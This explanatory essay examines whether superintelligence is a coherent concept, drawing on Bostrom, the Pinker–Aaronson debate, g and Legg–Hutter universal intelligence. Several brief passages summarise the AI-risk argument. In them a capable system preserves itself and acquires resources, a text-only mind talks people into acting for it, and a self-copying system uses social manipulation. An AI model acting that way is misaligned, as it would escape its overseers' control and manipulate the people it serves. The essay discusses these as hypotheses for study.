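# Is superintelligence a coherent concept, and can persuasive ability be separated from general capability?

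## What is superintelligence supposed to be?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking. Writers have imagined several ways to create one, including genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a machine), but the word now nearly always refers to artificial intelligence. The best-known arguments that AI could cause a global catastrophe centre on a superintelligence, so they may fail if the word has no definite meaning or if such a mind could never exist.

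### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The modern idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how engineers build AI today.

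The definition most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is vague, as the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online seminar on the book, warned its members. It doesn't specify how large the gap must be or which domains count. The qualifier "virtually all" is easier to justify, because some tasks limit how well anyone can perform. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players always draw, however intelligent they are.

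An earlier definition, from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), is more specific. It requires an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in almost every field, and it explicitly counts social skills and wisdom alongside creativity in science. This intellect could consist of computer chips or living tissue, and it need not be conscious. Because social skills are included, a machine that surpassed every living scientist but could not persuade anyone would not qualify. The definition makes a superintelligence socially skilled by stipulation, so whether a machine that excels at science would also excel at persuasion remains a question for experiment.

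A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks but does not necessarily far surpass them. Definitions vary widely, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects many of them. OpenAI's, for instance, requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. *Unsocial Intelligence* attributes such differences to values. It argues that intelligence, like health, is a concept that both describes and praises, so people who prize different abilities will disagree about what counts as intelligence.

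### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. The glossary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines *speed superintelligence* in nearly the same words.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on work that can be divided into parts, and its designers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The collective form seems to allow such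 groups to qualify, but the EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry requires performance that vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and no existing organisation comes near that.

The third form, quality superintelligence, is the hardest to define. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry defines it as an intelligence that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual analogy is with animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra even in a thousand years, and there may likewise be intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, however long they work.

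A reader who works at ten times normal speed can find a fact in a large library in a tenth of the usual time. Ten ordinary readers save less time than that unless they divide up the shelves sensibly. Speed and number are easy to quantify, but nobody knows what it would mean for a reader to be ten times better in quality. Much of the dispute over whether intelligence can be "far greater" than ours is about quality. Bostrom argues that the differences between the three forms matter mainly at the start, since a superintelligence of one form could eventually build the other two.

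### Intelligence and power

*Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, called it an embarrassing fact that we do not understand what we mean by "intelligence". This is at least partly because people use the word for several things.

Sometimes people mean a score on an intelligence test. At the start of the twentieth century, the Paris schools asked the psychologist Alfred Binet to find pupils who would need extra help. According to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), Binet and Theodore Simon could not test intelligence directly, so they looked for signs of it, such as memory, language and the ability to follow directions. Later testers also used vocabulary as a sign. The scores correlate moderately with one another and with some kinds of success in life. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin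 Boring complained that intelligence had become simply "what the tests test". Roitblat points out that the tests are harder to apply to machines, because they were designed for humans and a computer program may have absorbed thousands of similar questions beforehand.

Sometimes "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems, including ones that nobody has clearly defined. Deciding how to protect Venice from the sea, unlike winning at chess, has no fixed rules, known position or clear test of success, and much of the work is defining the problem. Roitblat reserves the term "general intelligence" for a system that can solve the whole range of problems, from well defined to poorly defined.

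Sometimes people mean success in reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, finds this sense in Bostrom's argument that a mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Some researchers have tried to turn goal-reaching into a formal measure. This sense is also the easiest to confuse with something other than intelligence, because success depends on resources too. A mediocre investor who inherits a fortune may end up richer than a brilliant one who starts with nothing.

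That something else is power, the ability to bring about outcomes in the world. Power depends on thinking, but also on resources, access, authority and trust. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement has very little of it. Something can also have a lot of power without much intelligence, and Bostrom gives an example, though for a different purpose. On 6 May 2010 a large seller on the American markets started a program that sold futures contracts faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth. This raised the volume, which made the first program sell even faster. Within a quarter of an hour, an automatic stop halted trading in the contracts. At the low point, about a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared. Bostrom remarks that the programs were not particularly intelligent. They had such a large effect because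 their owners had connected them to the market and allowed them to trade.

Some definitions of superintelligence combine cognitive ability with its effects. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe machine superintelligence as AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and is also "capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances". Including effects is reasonable in a policy paper, since governments care about them. But an argument about risk that used this definition would assume part of what it needs to prove, which is that a mind that thinks far better than people do would also get far more done.

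### How engineers make and test language models

Most of the evidence about these questions now comes from language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and it writes by predicting one small piece after another. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The model's scale is the amount of computation used in this main training run. Developers increase it by making the network larger, training it on more text, or both.

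After that run, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape how it behaves through further training, called post-training. People may rate its answers, or a program may check its solutions to maths problems, and the developers adjust the numbers to make better answers more likely. The same techniques can train a model to hold a conversation, write software or persuade. When a model is persuasive, researchers therefore have to ask whether the skill came with scale or from post-training.

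Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known correct answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. Researchers usually use scores from many benchmarks to estimate general capability, meaning how well a system performs across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Test questions can leak into the training text, however, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several reasons why benchmarks poorly reflect performance in real use.

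A correct answer also reveals little about how the solver reached it. Roitblat illustrates this with an old puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. One solver might try arrangements one by one, though even a full board allows more than 12 million. Another might notice that every domino covers one red and one black square, while the missing corners were the same colour. That leaves unequal numbers of red and black squares, so the task is impossible. Both solvers would get the same mark, but only the second has an idea that works on a larger board.

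Roitblat expected the language models of the time to fail at puzzles of this type unless the answer had already been published. That forecast is out of date. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and the best systems can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. Many benchmarks that looked difficult in 2025 are now easy for the leading models.

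### Three senses of "coherent"

Whether superintelligence, as Good and Bostrom defined it, is a coherent idea still depends partly on what "coherent" means, and critics have used the word in different ways.

At minimum, a coherent concept is free of contradiction. The concept of a square circle is not, because nothing could be both square and circular. Anyone who understands the two words can see this, and no discovery in physics could change it.

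A concept may also be coherent in the sense that people would recognise an instance if they met one. Perpetual motion machines are coherent in this sense. If an inventor built a wheel that drove a mill indefinitely without fuel, engineers could check for hidden batteries, wait, and eventually agree that it was a perpetual motion machine. But the laws of thermodynamics rule out such a wheel, so being able to recognise something is no evidence that it can exist.

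The strictest sense of coherence requires "superintelligence" to refer to one real and physically possible thing. The computer is an encouraging precedent. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose calculating machine in the 1830s but never finished it, and such machines existed only on paper for about a century before engineers built them. Babbage's contemporaries could not have worked out whether that would happen by thinking harder about the concept.

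Early doubts about Bostrom's book, several of which Brundage collected, mostly concern this strictest sense. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether intelligence is a single thing. He argued that it is only our name for being better at many mental tasks through many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of everybody else. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who later warned publicly about the dangers of AI, wondered in 2015 whether superintelligence is possible. He suggested that problems might grow in complexity so fast that machines would hit the same limits as people and end up about as smart as we are, with quicker access to knowledge. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours and are not superintelligent.

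A milder complaint is that experts do not agree on what the word means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say this of both "AGI" and "superintelligence", and warn that a shared term can create an illusion of consensus. That is a good reason to define one's terms, but it falls well short of showing that the concept is empty. As they note, privacy and fairness are contested in much the same way, and people still study both.

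The risk argument, as Brundage summarises it, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that a capable system would probably find it useful to preserve itself, improve its own thinking and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. A superintelligence with badly specified goals could therefore be disastrous for humanity. This argument would fail if the concept of superintelligence contradicted itself. If Hanson or Bengio were right, it would still hold in a weaker form, with slower progress or a lower ceiling on intelligence. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, raised objections of this kind in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

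A mind that met Bostrom's definition would still need a way to turn its intelligence into power. It might control machines, earn money or break into computer systems. Persuasion requires less than any of these, since a mind with only a text connection to the outside world could try to talk people into acting on its behalf.

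## Is the concept coherent, or only a name for an imagined power?

In June 2022 a group of academics and bloggers argued by email about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis kept finding simple questions it got wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander expected larger models to get them right. Steven Pinker wrote an essay giving his view, and Scott Aaronson published it on his blog with a reply and Pinker's rejoinder, under the title *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). A second round followed in July, and Aaronson continued both rounds in the comments.

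### Gadgets or a general mind

Pinker thought it was a mistake to ask whether bigger models would lead to AGI, because he considered the idea of a generally intelligent machine meaningless. In his opening essay he complained that most definitions were either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't explain "smarter". The mystical definitions describe a power to know everything and solve any problem. He added that no logician had worked out what general intelligence would consist of. Even Alan Turing had replaced the question with whether a machine could fool an observer.

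Pinker proposed that intelligence is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a strategy is intelligent therefore depends on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose, and a strategy can be smart under professional rules but stupid under college rules. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so it has to be built into the system from outside, and no physical system knows the laws of its world in every detail. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He doubted that anyone would care whether the best driving program was also a good babysitter, and he expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

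That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. Andrew Gauthier, one of the commenters, pointed out that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. The same player can learn both sets of basketball rules, drive a car and empty a dishwasher. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, argued that reaching almost any difficult goal takes some general ability to pursue goals, because a system has to set itself smaller goals and plan for them. She also noted that people used their brains to land on the moon, though evolution had shaped those brains for finding food on the savanna.

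These replies show that one mechanism can serve many goals, but it might still serve some much better than others. Davis, another participant in the discussion, doubted that even human genius is a single thing. He saw very little reason to think that what made Jane Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan exceptional.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. He instead offered the example of a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the original, and argued that almost anyone would call this superintelligent. He said that if there is one clear example, whether people can build such a thing is a question for engineers and no longer for philosophers. Pinker replied that Aaronson was putting off defining the word. He thought that people who worried about superintelligence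 were treating intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff" rather than as a collection of mechanisms that do particular things in particular ways. He saw the real dangers as equally particular, such as mass unemployment caused by systems that replace workers, or unfair decisions by systems that sort people.

### Superman and von Neumann

The July round began when the writer Sarah Constantin asked why Pinker accepted g as a measure of differences among people but would not extend it to machines. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker answered that g was irrelevant to AI and clarified what he meant by "incoherent". He wrote that anyone could define "superintelligence", just as they could define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and could even recognise one if they saw it, but he denied that superintelligence was physically realisable.

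Pinker's main analogy was Superman. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, great strength, X-ray vision, cold breath and so on, and a sceptic would agree that Superman had superpower if he existed. But no advanced physiology produces all these abilities together. Anabolic steroids increase speed and strength, but it would be silly to expect a large enough dose to produce the rest. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, using different technologies, and Pinker thought the concept of a superpower was useless for understanding any of them.

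Aaronson was surprised because he had thought Pinker was saying that we couldn't even recognise a superintelligence. Aaronson's standard for a coherent concept was that "we could recognize it if we saw it". He suggested a test based on the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and design early computers, and whose colleagues were in awe of how fast he understood things. A superintelligence would exceed von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person.

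Aaronson also argued that there was room for such a mind. The width of the birth canal limited human head size, and our ancestors had to carry their brains around and find enough food to run them. Evolution also did not select for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be odd if a brain that developed under these constraints were close to the best that physics allows.

In further replies, which Aaronson quoted in the comments, Pinker objected that "I'd recognise it" is a poor test in science. He compared it to the American judge Potter Stewart's test for pornography, which was that he knew it when he saw it. Pinker joked that by that standard he could recognise a square circle, because it would have four equal sides and all its points the same distance from the centre. His main complaint was that superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world" and is a projection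 of our imagination.

Aaronson answered that there was also a time when nuclear bombs and computers did not exist. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a machine for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would group such different abilities together, as if one superpower could supply them all.

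### What they actually disagreed about

Superintelligence is coherent if "coherent" means free of contradiction. Of the three ideas Pinker compared it to, only the square circle contradicts itself, and Aaronson noted that even a circle can be square if you measure distance along a grid of streets. Bostrom's definition isn't circular, and a circular definition would be uninformative rather than contradictory. His definition compares performance across domains, and anyone who finds "domains" too vague can replace it with a list of tasks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, did something like this in the June comments for a less ambitious idea, "useful general intelligence", which he described as a system that would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions. Pinker's criticism succeeds against an all-knowing mind, but neither Bostrom nor Aaronson required one.

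Pinker conceded that superintelligence is a coherent concept in the sense of being recognisable. Aaronson counted this as progress, and wrote in the July comments that Pinker was now simply predicting that no superintelligence would ever exist.

Still, Pinker had a reason to distrust recognition as a test, because most people can't judge von Neumann's mathematics and rely on mathematicians who can. James Cross, another commenter, worried that if a machine's thinking differed in kind from ours, we might be like apes trying to understand human speech.

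Something close to this has since happened in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had long worked towards a proof, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as "alien craziness". Mathematicians could still recognise the achievement before any of them understood it, because a computer had checked the proof. It would be much harder to recognise superhuman ability in politics or literature, where no program can check the answer.

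When it came to the strictest sense, Pinker ran two claims together, that superintelligence is physically impossible and that it isn't one thing.

Aaronson had the better argument about whether superintelligence is possible. Nothing about the human brain suggests that it sits at a physical limit. But this doesn't show how to build anything better. The von Neumann test also covers only understanding and insight, and leaves out the social skills that Bostrom listed in 1998.

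It was also hard to tell how strong a claim Pinker was making. A commenter called Ted tried to pin it down with a list of four, from strongest to weakest:

1. No possible sequence of text from a machine would count as superintelligent.
2. No ordinary computer could produce one.
3. No machine could do it within the laws of physics and the resources available on Earth.
4. No machine could do it with today's training methods and chips.

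Ted thought Pinker had started with one of the strongest claims and retreated to the one about physics and resources. But in places Pinker claimed even less. He compared superintelligence to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. He wrote that we will almost certainly never have them, because they would be extremely difficult to build and hardly worth having, not because they are physically impossible. He also asked what economic reason anyone would have to duplicate a whole human being when it is hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well.

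A commenter called Ilay gave an example that fits this argument. Machines already beat people at every specific physical task he could think of, but nobody has built one machine that beats people at all of them, because it would be difficult to build and would earn little money.

Aaronson thought this was mostly a question of timescale. A sceptic who warned Victorian engineers that every part of a computer would be extremely hard to build would have given them good practical advice, but would have been wrong to conclude that the idea of a computer made no sense.

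The remaining claim is that superintelligence isn't one thing. Superman and the general-purpose computer both have very different abilities, but only the computer's abilities share a mechanism. Engineers can encode music, letters and accounts as numbers, and a single processor can follow any set of instructions for manipulating numbers. Nothing similar connects flight with X-ray vision. Ada Lovelace suggested in 1843 that the machine Babbage had designed might compose music. She based this on how the machine worked, which is the kind of reasoning Pinker was asking for. Neither analogy can show whether thinking is more like computing or more like having superpowers.

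Brian J, a commenter defending Pinker, imagined engineers combining accounting, poetry, Go, driving, small talk and mathematics in one machine that does them all better than we do. He asked whether this would be just a machine with a long list of skills, or whether there would be a common thread that its makers could strengthen to give it powers beyond the list. Aaronson didn't think his worry depended on the answer, because he cared about what would happen once machines outperformed people at nearly everything, however they did it. Aryeh Englander similarly imagined a system that matches the best humans at strategic planning, research, engineering and social manipulation, and can copy itself millions of times. It would be just as dangerous if philosophers decided that "superintelligence" was an incoherent concept.

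I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is different, because it assumes that improvement in some abilities leads to improvement in others. Pinker's warning still applies here, since giving several abilities one name is no reason to expect them to appear together, or to expect that more of whatever improved one will improve the rest. Pinker's claim that there will never be a superintelligence is a forecast, and analysing the concept does little to support it.

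### Four years later

Some of Pinker's forecasts have held up poorly. He wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off how well it could fake one. He argued that this was because the program only extrapolates text and has no way to take in or express intentions. People now routinely use language models for both jobs, although Pinker could fairly say that this took post-training as well as scale.

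Pinker also doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found, such as failing to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points out that GPT-4 could do this sum, and that a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Pinker had already written in 2022 that even if the blunders disappeared, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching AGI.

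Aaronson was closer to the truth than Pinker about self-driving cars. Pinker thought machines were "years if not decades" from surpassing human drivers, while Aaronson believed the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already close to human levels of safety. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the company reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. But the cars are also good evidence for Pinker's view of how progress happens, since they came from many years of engineering aimed specifically at driving. The phrase "better and better gadgets" describes a driverless taxi well, but it doesn't fit a chatbot that can write a legal brief, translate a poem and prove a theorem.

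Pinker has kept his basic position. In a February 2023 interview quoted in the LessWrong post *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)*, he called AGI incoherent in the way that "a 'general machine' is incoherent". The comparison is a poor one, because a computer is a general machine for anything people can turn into calculation. He added that we would probably always have devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not others.

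In September 2026, Pinker (2026) called most scenarios in which AI wipes us out preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he also summarised his view that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He doesn't use the word "incoherent" in that summary. He was still criticising predictions of extinction in late November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

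Another sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, now argues almost entirely about feasibility. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't know whether they are possible.

Aaronson has moved much further. In the June 2022 post he compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to Covid. In February 2020 many serious people looked for reasons why the alarming forecasts must be wrong, and by March they were asking why nobody had prepared. He placed his own view of AI at around 26 February. In September 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that "the wild prophecies have come true". He complained about people who name a feat that would change their minds and then, when AI achieves it, name another.

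In the same post, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes, Aaronson says that the Singularity, the point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition, has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again, but he still unloads the dishwasher. In 2022 Pinker listed a dishwasher-emptier among the separate gadgets worth building. Pinker's 2023 prediction that devices would beat us at some challenges and not others is still true, although the list of things they can't do is now much shorter.

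Alexander thinks the conceptual dispute is unnecessary. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that some later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass us. Comparing the two models is easy because GPT-6 is better at nearly everything, just as an athlete who wins all five events of a pentathlon wins overall under any sensible scoring system. Comparing AI with people is harder while each is still better at some tasks, because the result depends on how much each task counts, unless both can be compared on a single underlying quantity.

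## Can intelligence be defined as a single quantity?

The best-known candidate for a single underlying quantity is g, the general factor of intelligence. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a LessWrong post, reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the maths and verbal sections of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

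To estimate g, psychologists use the weighted average of test scores that captures the most variation between people. With two tests correlated at 0.72, this average captures 86% of the variation. If the scores were unrelated, it would capture 50%, no more than either test captures alone. IQ is an estimate of g made in roughly this way.

The existence of g doesn't rule out separate talents. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a popular view in which g is at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it. Someone might have a high g and also an unusually good ear for music. Two people with the same IQ can therefore have different skills.

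### Extrapolating g

Aaronson reported that Sarah Constantin asked Pinker whether g would still mean something beyond the human range. Because g correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, she thought it might measure something real enough to extend well past the cleverest person who ever lived, if not to infinity.

Pinker replied that g is like the overall score in a pentathlon or a consumer magazine's rating of a car. Good swimmers tend to be good at fencing and shooting, and cars with powerful engines tend to have good suspension and sound systems. But these scores don't explain how bodies or engines work, and nobody could design a better car by extrapolating its rating. Pinker suspected that g reflects the general fitness of the nervous system.

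His car example shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Manufacturers put good engines and good speakers in the same cars because the same customers will pay for both, but doubling the engine's power would not improve the speakers. If the correlation between human abilities has a similar outside cause, machines that lack this cause may not show the same pattern, and we would have to measure their abilities to find out.

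The IQ scale also has no meaning far above the human range, because it works by comparing people with each other. Testers set the average at 100 and adjust the scale so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or higher. A score of 200 would indicate how rare the result is, not that the person has twice as much of anything as someone with an IQ of 100.

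Pinker pointed out that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, it had existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could memorise far longer strings of digits than any human, and old-fashioned programs also beat people at vocabulary questions and other parts of IQ tests. None of these programs could drive a car or find a cure for cancer. He thought asking for the IQ of GPT-3 made no sense.

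Aaronson was less sure. He guessed that dolphins would have higher IQs than cows under any reasonable way of extending IQ to animals. He also noted that language models had mastered arithmetic first and then multi-step word problems, and that researchers were now working on competition problems, which is the same order in which human students progress. He asked why this should happen unless the models were gaining more of some general "mathematical ability".

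The models have since gone beyond competitions to proving new theorems, so the order he described has continued. But a simpler explanation for this order is that hard problems contain easier ones. For example, nobody can solve a word problem about adding apples if they can't add. This would produce the same order in people and machines even if mathematical ability consisted of many separate skills, and it gives no reason to expect a good mathematician to be a good negotiator.

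### A formula for machine intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without relying on human test scores. They compared definitions from psychologists and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that can observe and act. Pinker's definition is similar, but he saw many separate intelligences, while Legg and Hutter added up an agent's success across all environments.

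In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Because the environment provides the rewards, it also determines the goal. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy.

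The formula for universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
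- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for all the environments.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

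The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the sum would have no limit. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this principle too. Most people would say that 10 comes next in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, and its next value is 58. On the test, 10 is the correct answer because it follows from a simpler rule.

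A string of a trillion zeros is very simple in this sense despite its length, because a short program can print it. Most random strings, by contrast, have no description much shorter than themselves. No program can calculate K in every case, so researchers can only approximate an agent's universal intelligence.

### The choice of reference machine

Even with unlimited computing power, the score would depend on the reference machine. A reference machine is like a programming language, and a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another.

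Suppose there are only two environments, a card game and a maze. Agent A scores 0.9 in the card game and 0.2 in the maze. Agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the card game is one bit long and the shortest program for the maze is two bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. On another machine, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

| Agent | Card game | Maze | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
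|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.6875 |

Agent A is more intelligent than B on the first machine and less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking. Switching machines lengthens a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. This is a minor correction for many purposes, but complexity is an exponent in their formula, so even a ten-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

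*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this problem can be. The paper studies AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI achieves the highest possible universal intelligence when the agent and the test use the same reference machine.

To give AIXI a low score, they imagined an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then changed the reference machine so that this environment received nearly all the weight. If the environment receives 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to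 the maximum. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One reply is that nobody would choose such strange machines. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple machine. The results looked much the same after various small changes to the machine. They called the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They took some comfort in the first machine they tried having worked, but acknowledged that this was only one data point.

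However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to find a stable average over all machines, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction than for action. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that with enough data, a predictor's forecasts stop depending on the reference machine. A weather forecaster with odd initial beliefs can correct them because she sees the next day's weather whatever she predicts, but an agent that believes a certain door leads to disaster may never open it, and so never discover its mistake. More data also can't fix the scoring formula, because whoever sets the test chooses its weights.

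These weights amount to a judgement about which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related criticism when they list universal intelligence among the proposals that are presented as purely technical but rest on unexamined values.

### Better at everything

Agent C beats both A and B in the card game and in the maze, so it ranks first whatever positive weights we give the two tasks. We can therefore call C better at everything without having a single scale of intelligence or agreeing on how much mazes matter.

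Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works in much the same way, since "greatly exceeds" can apply to each domain separately. The words "virtually all" weaken this a little because they allow exceptions. If a machine beat humans in every domain but one, someone could still rank humans higher by giving that domain nearly all the weight, but they would have to defend that choice.

"Everything" can't include every conceivable environment, though. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in some. Wherever two agents would act differently, we can invent an environment that rewards the supposedly worse agent's choice and punishes the other's. For example, a maze could reward only agents that walk into the first wall. So agent C can only exist if we restrict the list of environments. Bostrom does this with the phrase "domains of interest",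 but someone then has to decide which domains are of interest.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, leads to a similar conclusion. They proved that if every possible problem is equally likely, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average. Suppose a program has seen seven zeros and has to predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every string of digits is equally likely, half the strings that begin with seven zeros continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so no method can do better than guessing.

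People often cite this theorem against the idea of general intelligence, as a commenter did on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson replied that he had heard it at least 50 times in 25 years, never from a theoretical computer scientist, and that it had never helped. The real world is full of patterns, and we almost never care how well a method does in a completely random world, where our own brains would not work either. The theorem does show that any successful learner has to make assumptions about its world, but some assumptions, such as that the future will resemble the past, help with an enormous range of problems.

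### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his blog The Technium, is one of the best-known attacks on the view that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. There is no scientific basis for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours.

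Kelly is probably right about the squirrel, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Agent C is still better than A even though the card game and the maze are separate dimensions. Similarly, an agent that remembers acorns as well as a squirrel and can do everything a human can would be smarter than both.

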